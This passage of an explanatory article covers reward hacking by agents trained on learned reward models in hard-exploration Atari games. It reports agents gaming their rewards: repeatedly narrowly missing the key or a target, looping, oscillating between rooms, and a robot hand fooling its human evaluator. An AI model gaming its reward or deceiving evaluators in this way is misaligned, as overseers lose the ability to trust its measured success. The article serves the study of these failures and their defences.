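# False positive rewards and reward hacking from learned reward models in hard-exploration games

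## Why sparse rewards make games hard, and what a learned reward changes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. In a video game, this reward usually comes from the score. In hard-exploration games, the score changes so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never sees a change, so it has little to learn from.

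One remedy is a learned reward model, a trained network that scores the agent's behaviour. The score serves as the reward, either alone or added to the game's points. Developers have trained such models on people's choices between video clips, on written instructions and on captioned pictures. They have also used general-purpose language models and vision-language models to judge in words whether, or how well, the agent did a task.

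All of these scorers make mistakes. A scorer gives a false positive reward when it rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the goal or instruction, and a false negative reward when it fails to reward behaviour that does. These errors would matter little if the scorer only graded play, but the agent trains on the scores and learns to do more of whatever is rewarded. Reward hacking occurs when the agent learns behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving the intended task. Games are convenient for studying this because the game program records whether the player took the key or left the room, which gives a measure of true success that does not depend on the scorer.

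### The first room

The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player steers an explorer through underground chambers, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. The first reward comes from picking up a key in the first room. To reach it, the explorer must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. If the explorer slips on the way, the player loses a life.

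At each step the agent receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the route to the key at about 70 elementary decisions. If γ = 0.99, an agent that knows the route and is at the start of the room discounts the key's reward to 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, of its full value.

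The room is therefore hard because the reward is sparse, not because of discounting. The reward is zero almost everywhere and positive only when the agent reaches a goal. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, write it as a function that equals some constant r if the next state is a goal state and 0 otherwise. Under such a reward, every policy that misses the key has the same return. An agent that falls to its death on the third ladder earns as much as one that walks off the first ledge, so the reward gives training no signal that the first agent came closer.

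The agent has to find its first reward by luck, which becomes much less likely when several things must go right in a row. If it passes each of n subgoals with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. At p = 1/10, it passes five subgoals once in 100,000 attempts and ten once in ten billion. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product of this kind, with one factor for each of the ladders, the rope and the skull, and estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

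Salimans and Chen illustrate how exploration time grows with a toy problem, the blind cliff walk. The agent stands on a path of N positions and has two actions, one of which moves it forward while the other drops it off the cliff and returns it to the start. The only reward is at the far end. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get there, about a million for N = 20 and a billion for N = 30. Their method starts the agent just before the goal in a recorded human game, lets it learn the last move, and then shifts the starting point backwards a little at a time. The work then grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ. Their agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly above the 71,500 in the recording. But the method requires someone who can already finish the task, and the result was fragile. The average score dropped to about 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game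 repeats the previous action a quarter of the time so that an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence.

Brute force can reach the first key, since half a million steps is few compared with the billions of frames that later experiments used. Standard methods with no special exploration technique reliably score about 2,500 points. The later obstacles are harder. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors, and the level has four keys and six doors. Each key opens any door but disappears once used, so the player has to skip two easier doors, each of which would give an immediate reward, to save keys for the last two. In Pitfall!, another Atari game, standard methods have typically found no positive reward.

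### Paying for novelty

When a game does not reward progress, the developer can add an exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not they help with the task. The agent trains on the sum rₜ = eₜ + iₜ, where eₜ is the game's reward at step t and iₜ is the bonus. In a small maze, the developer can count the visits n(s) to each square s and set the bonus to 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). Counting fails on screen images because the agent will see most of them no more than once.

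*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. Random network distillation, or RND, feeds each screen x to two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and its output f(x) is an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network is trained to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², rescaled to keep its size steady over training. The error is small on screens similar to those the predictor has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so a new room gives a large bonus on the first visit and a smaller one on each later visit.

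RND bases its bonus on the error in predicting meaningless numbers, which a fixed function computes from the current screen. Earlier bonuses used the error in predicting what would happen next, which is more natural but suffers from the "noisy TV" problem: an agent that earns reward from surprise will settle in front of a screen of static, since static never becomes predictable. RND avoids this because chance plays no part in the right answer. Burda and colleagues tested the difference by switching the bonus to prediction of the next screen's features and leaving the rest of the system alone. The resulting agent ended up oscillating between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, made it impossible to predict which side of the boundary the agent would be on next, so the bonus there never ran out. The agent averaged 400 points, against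 8,152 for RND, 2,497 for PPO (a common training algorithm, here with no bonus) and 4,753 for an average human player.

That oscillation is a small example of false reward. The bonus was supposed to measure discovery, but at one spot it measured randomness, and the agent learned to exploit that. RND has a milder version of the same problem. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stay rare in the agent's experience and so keep looking new.

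Raising the discount factor γ for the game's own reward from 0.99 to 0.999 also greatly improved the scores in these experiments. This makes sense in a game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, because a reward 500 steps away keeps under 1% of its value at 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999. The bonus worked better at 0.99. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) later refined the bonus by rewarding progress in learning rather than raw error, and reports scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

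### How far exploration alone has got

The largest gains came from no longer training a policy on the bonus. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed between 2019 and 2021, keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached. It picks one, restores the saved state of the game at that point, explores from there, and adds any new places it finds. The agent never has to relearn the way to the frontier, but someone has to decide what counts as a place. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes the version that uses knowledge of the game, where a place in Montezuma's Revenge is a combination of level, room, keys and coarse position, all of which the program can read from the console's memory. The version without such knowledge scored 43,791 on the game.

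The best recent result without game-specific knowledge is far higher. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run 128 copies of the game side by side in four groups. Each copy plays nearly at random for a short stretch. When one loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the survivor in its group with the most points, breaking ties by the highest RND error on the screen. A second phase trains an ordinary policy on the best trajectories using Salimans and Chen's backward method. Over ten such training runs, the policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best run reached 263,111. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked the survivor at random instead of by RND error, the search did not finish the first level.

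Both methods rely on saving and restoring the game during training, which a simulator allows but a physical robot generally does not. Agents that have to play a single game forward from the start remain much weaker. Lintunen and Machado's agent, which discovers reusable multi-step skills, outscored the agents they compared it with in Montezuma's Revenge but did not surpass the human reference score, and no agent in their comparison achieved a positive return in Pitfall!. Even so, a learned reward in these games should be compared with a good exploration method, because beating random play or PPO without an exploration bonus is weak evidence of its value.

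Reward hacking can also happen without a learned reward model, and what counts as hacking depends on what the designer intended. Mhammedi and Cohan had to guard against exploits of the game's own scoring. In one treasure room, a player can repeat a sequence of moves to collect 1,000 points each time, indefinitely, instead of going on to the next level, so their evaluation discards any game with 30 or more of these rewards in a row. They also found a previously undocumented bug. If the agent has a key and jumps from a rope onto a certain platform, the game uses up the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this indefinitely. They wrote a detector for the bug and treated the copies that triggered it as dead. However, they accepted policies that wait near the first room for the key to reappear, because this is a feature of the game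 and some levels require it.

### Progress, noise and exploitable error

An exploration bonus does not depend on the task, so an agent gets as much reward for reaching a new dead end as for reaching a new room with a key in it. Burda and colleagues' agent only rarely found the strategy of saving keys for the last doors. A learned reward model can in principle guide the agent toward the task by rewarding actions that a person would recognise as progress. Whether it does so depends on which behaviour it rewards, and rewards with very different effects are easy to confuse.

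A model may reward the agent for reaching the foot of the first ladder while the key is still far away. If the instruction was to climb down the ladder, this reward is not a false positive, because the agent has made real progress by following the instruction. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up the learning of a distant goal is called reward shaping, and it is the purpose of using such a model.

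Now suppose that the model gives a false reward on one frame in a hundred, regardless of what the frame shows. Every policy collects the same average amount of false reward per step, so the agent cannot raise that rate by going somewhere else or acting differently. The errors still make returns more variable, which slows learning. Where a mistake can end the game early, they also slightly favor staying alive, because a longer game collects more false rewards.

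Errors in a reward model are harmful when the agent can trigger them. Suppose a model rewards standing under the key as if the agent had taken it. A policy that happens to pass that spot gets more reward, so training makes the visits more frequent until the agent stays there. An error rate measured on ordinary play is a poor predictor of this behavior, because the policy moves away from ordinary play and towards the places where the model is wrong. A frozen reward model, which developers don't update while the policy trains against it, keeps rewarding that spot for as long as training lasts. In RND, by contrast, the predictor keeps learning, so the bonus at any one place usually shrinks.

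Learned reward models may be prone to exploitable errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues use "false positive rewards" to mean rewards for behaviour that meets only some of an instruction's conditions. They point out that a network trained by small continuous adjustments tends to give a near miss a reduced score instead of none. A half-trained agent also produces mostly near misses. They also argue that false positives slow learning.

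### Two calculations

Sparse tasks make false positives numerous relative to true ones even when the model is good. Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent reaches one true subgoal in it. The model always recognises the subgoal, and it errs on 1% of the other 999 steps. It then pays 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false rewards for one true reward, and the share of its payments that are right is

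1 / (1 + 9.99) ≈ 9%.

A developer who tested this model frame by frame would find it correct 99% of the time, but the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of its rewards to be correct. That assumes the agent reaches one subgoal per thousand steps, and random play finds the first key far less often, once in half a million steps. At that rate, the same model would give some 5,000 false rewards for each true one. False rewards scattered at random mostly cancel out as noise, but if they cluster on a particular view of the room, the agent is rewarded many times for finding that view before it ever touches the key.

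The other calculation concerns an agent that has found such a place. Let γ = 0.99, and let the model pay 0.1 for every step that the agent spends standing in the wrong spot. The value of staying there is

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

Suppose a learned reward model wrongly gives an agent 0.1 for every step it stands still, and the discount factor is 0.99. Standing still indefinitely is then worth 10, while a true goal reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Standing still is about 27 times better, and just four steps of it (0.39) are worth more than the goal. An agent that stands still is therefore correctly optimising the rewards it was given.

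A more patient agent does no better. With γ = 0.999, the value of reaching the goal rises to 0.90, but the value of standing still rises to 100. Even this comparison favors the goal too much, because it assumes the agent knows the goal exists. In a hard-exploration game it usually does not, so it has no goal reward to weigh against the false one.

### Shaping that a loop cannot exploit

The same failure appeared long before anyone used large networks as reward models. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward during the half of each lap when it was heading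 towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe from this. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, add to the original reward the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted added rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The added reward therefore shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

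In a loop, s_T equals s₀, so without discounting the shaping rewards sum to exactly zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the idea with the principle that shaping rewards should sum to zero around any cycle. With discounting, a single lap can leave a small remainder, but later rewards offset it and the total over the whole future is still −Φ(s₀), so looping gains nothing over any other course. The wrong spot from the previous calculation loses its attraction for the same reason. If Φ is mistakenly 10 there and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.99, stepping onto the spot gives a reward of 9.9. Each further step on it gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and the discounted sum of those losses is −9.9, which cancels the initial reward.

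Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) covers rewards learned from data and characterises all changes to the reward that preserve optimal policies.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. A bad potential is therefore a bad first guess, which the agent can correct with experience. If the agent reaches the goal only once in half a million steps, that correction may take longer than anyone is prepared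 to train.

A developer can use a learned score in this way by treating the model's score for the current state as Φ and rewarding only the discounted change in it. A model that adds a positive reward for every match it detects lacks this protection, even when each reward is correct, because that reward is never subtracted later. Suppose a model gives a reward of 1 each time the agent descends the first ladder as instructed, and climbing up and coming down again takes 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats this forever collects a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 5.5, counting from its first reward, while a reward of 1 for the key, 70 decisions away, is worth 0.49.

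## Reward models trained on human preferences in Atari games

People can often tell which of two attempts at a game is better even when they can't write a formula for scoring them. A developer can use these judgments to train a reward model, which then scores all of the agent's play, including the parts nobody watched. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this for nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

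The experiments are dated. The reward model was a small network that learned visual features from scratch, and the best-equipped agents scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a small fraction of what Mhammedi and Cohan's policies reach. The experiments are still worth studying because Ibarz and colleagues trained agents both with and without continued labelling and could check the learned reward against the game's own score.

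In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences alone. Ibarz and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. In a hard game, an agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so the labeller has little to compare. Preferences also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of the labeller's time. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations, which are recordings of expert play, to try to address both weaknesses.

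### From clips to rewards

The agent first learns to copy demonstrations by an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each game. It chooses actions using a network that estimates how much future reward each one will bring. One term in the training loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training.

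The agent then plays, and a program cuts random clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, from its play. The labeller sees two clips and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the program discards it. The reward model r̂ takes recent screen images as input and outputs one number per step. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen so that no network could get the reward from it.

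To learn from the labels, the reward model has to predict them. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of r̂ over the 25 steps of each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores and a relative of the Elo ratings in chess, gives the probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 as

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

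loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)],

where (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the labeller preferred clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2 and (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose clip 1 shows the explorer taking the key, clip 2 shows him waiting on a ladder, and the untrained model's rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is then P(1 ≻ 2) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller does prefer clip 1, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training reduces it by raising the first total and lowering the second. Once the first total is 3 higher than the second, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the labeller had preferred clip 2, the loss would have started at 1.31, and training would have lowered the first total and raised the second. If the labeller had judged the clips equally good, training would have moved the totals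 closer together.

The formula uses only each clip's total, so a label does not show which of the 25 steps led to the preference. The model can put the reward on the step where the explorer touches the key or on an earlier step where he jumps towards it, and it will predict this label equally well either way. Only pairs that include a missed jump can distinguish the two. Labels also don't record how much better the preferred clip is, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it does to one worth 100.

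After this start, the agent and the reward model train together for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the current model's rewards. The labeller compares some new clips, and the reward model trains again on all the labels so far. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so the program rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. The same formula works when a language model supplies the preferences, as in later experiments on NetHack.

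### What preferences and demonstrations achieved

Six of the nine games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) came from the earlier work on preferences. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a later Atari agent, also lists the last two among the games that researchers widely regard as hard to explore.

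Each run lasted 50 million agent steps, or 200 million frames. The largest schedule had 6,800 labels, each comparing a pair of clips, and others had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Even 6,800 pairs cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most runs, a program labelled the pairs by comparing the true game scores of the two clips. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning did the labelling.

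Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, more labels did not help an agent that had no demonstrations. The sparse rewards that make ordinary training fail also leave the simulated labeller with little to compare, because it has to declare a tie whenever neither clip contains any points. If one clip in a hundred contains points, only about 2% of random pairs have a winner, or about 135 of 6,800 labels. If the agent never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge, every pair is a tie.

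Demonstrations changed this, and a single recorded episode was typically enough for a large improvement. They also supplied free labels. The program paired each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip from the expert's and marked the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labelled pairs without asking anyone. These automatic labels raised the scores in all three hard-exploration games. In Private Eye they were essential, since preference labels without them left the agent much worse off than plain imitation. With the full schedule, simulated labels and automatic labels, the average scores were:

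| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent trained on the learned reward | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Both agents in the table had access to the demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the true score also finished far below the expert, so the reward model accounts for only a small part of the gap between the expert and the agent with the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because the reward model's labels covered under 1% of the play, while the agent trained on the true score received the true reward at every step.

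### Training against a frozen model

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, because the reward model had already been trained on all its labels. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves for these three games, one run each, show the reward from the model rising while the game score collapses.

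The list *Specification Gaming Examples*, a collection of such failures that DeepMind (2020) presented when it had around 60 entries, describes what the agents were doing:

- In Hero, the agent fired shots that looked as if they would hit a spider and narrowly missed.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, it made a move that seemed to lead to taking the key, and the model paid before the explorer had it. He never took it.
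- In Private Eye, it went through actions that seemed to lead to catching a suspect, and did not catch one.

All of these are false positive rewards for a partial match. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this error, in which the reward model assigns credit to the approach instead of the result. In the runs that produced the models, the approach and the result presumably occurred together often enough for the labels to be consistent with rewarding either.

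A near miss can bring more total reward than a success because the agent can repeat it. A spider disappears when it is killed, and a key disappears for a while when the explorer takes it, but a missed key is still there. Suppose that the model gives a reward of 1 for taking the key and 0.5 for a jump that misses, and that the agent can jump again every 20 steps. At the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, missing forever gives a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 2.7. The agent therefore does better by missing, even though the model correctly gives a higher reward for taking the key.

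Ibarz and colleagues added up the learned reward and the true score over stretches of 1,000 steps and found that the two agreed well in most games, at least for models trained on simulated labels. The agreement was weaker over 25 steps, which a developer who checked only whole games would have missed. The researchers attribute the reward hacking to this weaker agreement, in games where an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

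*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites the frozen-model result alongside agents trained on ordinary game scores in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. Those agents settled into loops that repeatedly collected a small reward. Unlike the behavior in the frozen-model result, the loops earned real points.

### Why human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge

In most of the nine games, agents with human labels did about as well as agents with simulated ones. They did clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and in Montezuma's Revenge the learned reward bore little relation to the score. That comparison had only one run with human labels, so its details are tentative. Ibarz and colleagues identify several causes of the poorer results.

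One problem is that the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to the simulated labels at various rates. Mistakes at the contractors' rate had a minor effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. The reason may be that when rewards are rare, false preferences can outnumber true ones. If 135 of 6,800 pairs have a true winner and the labeller wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the rest, the model receives about 333 false preferences and fewer than 135 true ones. Errors on unrelated screens partly cancel out, but when errors fall on similar screens, there are few correct labels to outweigh them.

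The training already allowed for some mistakes by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. This caps the loss from any one wrong label at −ln 0.05, or about 3, and so limits how far the network shifts to fit it. It does not help identify which labels are wrong.

The contractors also marked down clips in which the explorer died, although losing a life doesn't reduce the score in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent became passive. A death is easy to see in a 1.7-second clip, but progress towards a distant key usually isn't. If the penalty for dying is as large as the reward for the key, trying for the key is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. An agent that is still learning to jump the skull fails far more often than that, so it gets more reward by staying where it is.

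The annotators also tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour. The agent could earn reward for heading the right way without ever arriving, like the bicycle that circled its starting point.

Well-meant shaping by the labellers also backfired in games that don't require hard exploration. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball drop and taking an easy hit at the restart. Human labels worked better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and Ibarz and colleagues think the labellers' implicit shaping was probably the reason.

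### What continued labelling costs and assumes

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, and they conclude that continued human labelling during training is an effective defence in Atari games. This makes sense, because once the agent spends much of its time missing the key, the labeller sees clips of the misses and marks them down, and the model's next update removes the reward. They did see scores fall temporarily as the model's reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

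Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours of work. The contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent completed some 12 rounds in that time. A full run of 500 rounds therefore lasts more than ten days, and someone has to be available to label throughout. Between sessions, the agent trains for 1.2 million steps and can keep exploiting any loophole it has found in the reward model.

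Labelling also decreases during training, from roughly 50 pairs per round at the start to 5 at the end, based on the published schedule. With five pairs, the labeller sees 250 of the round's 100,000 steps. If a hack takes up 5% of the agent's play by then, the labeller sees one clip of it about every two rounds. The labeller therefore sees a hack that develops late in training only once it takes up a sizeable share of play, and might never see a rare but harmful one.

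A bigger assumption is that the labeller recognises the hack. The simulated labeller always does, because it uses the true score and a near miss scores nothing, but a person watching 1.7 seconds of video may be fooled. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot hand from the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that learned to move between the camera and an object. The human evaluator thought it was grasping the object, and more labels from that camera angle would have reinforced the error.

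The reward pits are also evidence against the case for continued labelling, since they formed while people were still labelling. The agent raised the learned reward without getting further in the game, which was the real goal. This failure matters even if one doesn't call it hacking, on the grounds that the agent did what the labellers had preferred in short clips. The case for continued labelling is strong when the labeller is accurate and judges by the real goal, but these experiments do not support it for human labellers in Montezuma's Revenge.

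Freezing a reward model does not always harm performance. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained agents on frozen reward models in seven simpler tasks. In five, the agents matched an agent trained on the true reward. In the other two, the frozen model contained errors and performance collapsed, and in one run with a simulated four-legged walker, the predicted return rose far above what the walker could have earned.

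### Screening experience before training on it

Opryshko and colleagues used frozen models only as a comparison for their method, MCVL, which is meant to stop hacking without human involvement. It first fits a reward model and a value estimate to past experience known to contain no hacking. It then accepts or rejects each new experience (a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state) as training data for the agent.

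The test runs as follows. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent simply stores the experience. Otherwise the program makes two copies of the agent and trains each for the same number of steps, one with the new experience in its memory and one without. It plays both copies forward for n steps from the same starting states and scores each with

Ĝ = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

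where r̂ₜ is the reward model's output at step t and Q is the estimate of all reward after step n. Both are held fixed during the comparison. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If it scores lower, the program throws the experience away and restarts the episode.

In one test task, an agent earns reward for moving a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives a spurious 5 points, and collecting them repeatedly requires pushing the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from this bonus pursues that cell. The reward model was not trained on the bonus and still rewards upward moves, so it gives this copy a lower score, and the agent never learns from the bonus.

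Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is never off by more than ε, the test rejects any experience whose inclusion would lower the true return by more than 2ε, but nothing guarantees that ε is small. In four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while standard agents hacked the reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the control tasks. Without the initial clean data, MCVL did no better than the standard agent.

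Another defence penalises the policy for straying from a trusted one. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* reports that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ, outperformed the usual KL penalty in experiments covering five environments. Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any penalty strength would favour the ideal policy over both the trusted policy and the hacking one. In one of their gridworlds, no strength did so in any run, and in the others the result varied with the type of policy and penalty. This approach is poorly suited to hard-exploration games, because if the trusted policy never reaches the key, the penalty would discourage the agent from reaching it.

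MCVL would probably not have prevented the hacking in Ibarz and colleagues' frozen-model runs. It catches rewards that conflict with the existing reward model, but in those runs the reward model itself gave too much reward for narrowly missing the key. A copy of the agent that learned to miss the key repeatedly would have scored higher under that model, so the test would have accepted it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent circles to collect boosts instead of following the course.

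Opryshko and colleagues did not test MCVL in a hard-exploration game, where the clean starting data it needs would be harder to get. In the control tasks, random play was enough because it showed ordinary movement and rarely triggered the spurious bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play hardly ever triggers the real reward either, so a model fitted to it would have almost no examples of progress to use in detecting a hack. Demonstrations could provide those examples, and Opryshko and colleagues suggest them as a source of starting data.

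## Partial credit for written instructions in Montezuma's Revenge

Written instructions take far less human time than thousands of comparisons between clips. Someone who knows the game writes a few sentences once, and a network scores how well the agent's play matches them. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) lists seven instructions for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that carries out all seven still has no points, because the game awards none until the agent gets the key. A standard agent scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. When Kaplan and colleagues rewarded it for reaching hand-picked places in the room, it averaged 400 points and consistently got out of the room.

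Picking places by hand takes work in every new room. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney instead trained a network called LEARN (Language-Action Reward Network) to do the scoring from free-form sentences.

### Scoring actions against a sentence

LEARN takes as input the instruction and a list of 18 numbers, one for each joystick action, but not the screen. Each number is the fraction of the agent's steps so far in which it chose that action. If the agent has pressed "left" in 60 of 100 steps and "down" in the other 40, the list has 0.6 for "left", 0.4 for "down" and 0 for every other action.

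For training data, Goyal and colleagues cut 2,708 three-second clips from recordings of people playing. They paid online workers to write what they would tell a friend to do to play that way, which gave 6,870 usable descriptions. The network learned to tell real pairs of action shares and descriptions from false ones, in which either the description came from another clip or the action shares were random. It outputs a probability p that the two are related and 1 − p that they are not. The difference between these is the potential, φ = p − (1 − p), and at each step the agent receives

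γφ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

on top of the game's reward. This is the potential-based form, in which later rewards take back earlier ones.

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks in various rooms. Each task began at a fixed position and gave a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal, usually past an obstacle or two. They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on each task, using three workers' descriptions and ten runs per description. Agents with language rewards completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without them, and reached 903 about 30% sooner. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks, slower in one and no different in three.

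These tasks were separate pieces of the game, and many were not hard to explore. An agent without language help succeeded about once every 550 steps on average, whereas random play from the start of the game finds the first key about once every half a million steps. Learning speed varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average does not represent every task. Goyal and colleagues gave neither agent an exploration bonus, so their comparison does not show whether sentences help an agent that already explores well.

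The task that got worse is an early case of false credit. One of its descriptions was "go down the rope and to the bottom". During training, LEARN's score correlated at 0.56 with the share of steps spent moving right, 0.54 with moving left, and only 0.33 with moving down. Goyal and colleagues found that the network was generally unreliable on descriptions containing "jump", probably because players usually jump while moving sideways and people use the same word for all three kinds of jump.

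In one task, the agent learned faster than without language even with random noise added to the potential. That result doesn't apply to the rope errors, which the agent could exploit by moving sideways.

Action shares also leave out most of what an instruction means. They are the same for "go left, then down" and "go down, then left", and for jumping over a skull and jumping on an empty floor. Goyal and colleagues list both limits, but the method still worked, probably because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended LEARN to match video with the instruction, and on 15 tasks its agents succeeded more often on average than those using LEARN.

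### What it takes to follow an instruction

Huang and colleagues argue that such results look good because the agents without language were weak. They tested language rewards on longer tasks, with an exploration bonus in the comparison. The main one was room A2, the first room of the game, for which they took these directions from a game forum (in paraphrase):

1. Go down the ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt.
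2. Jump to the yellow rope, then to the platform on the right.
3. Go down the next ladder, wait for the skull and jump over it.
4. Climb the ladder at the left end and jump to get the key.
5. Return to the start and leave through the door on the left.

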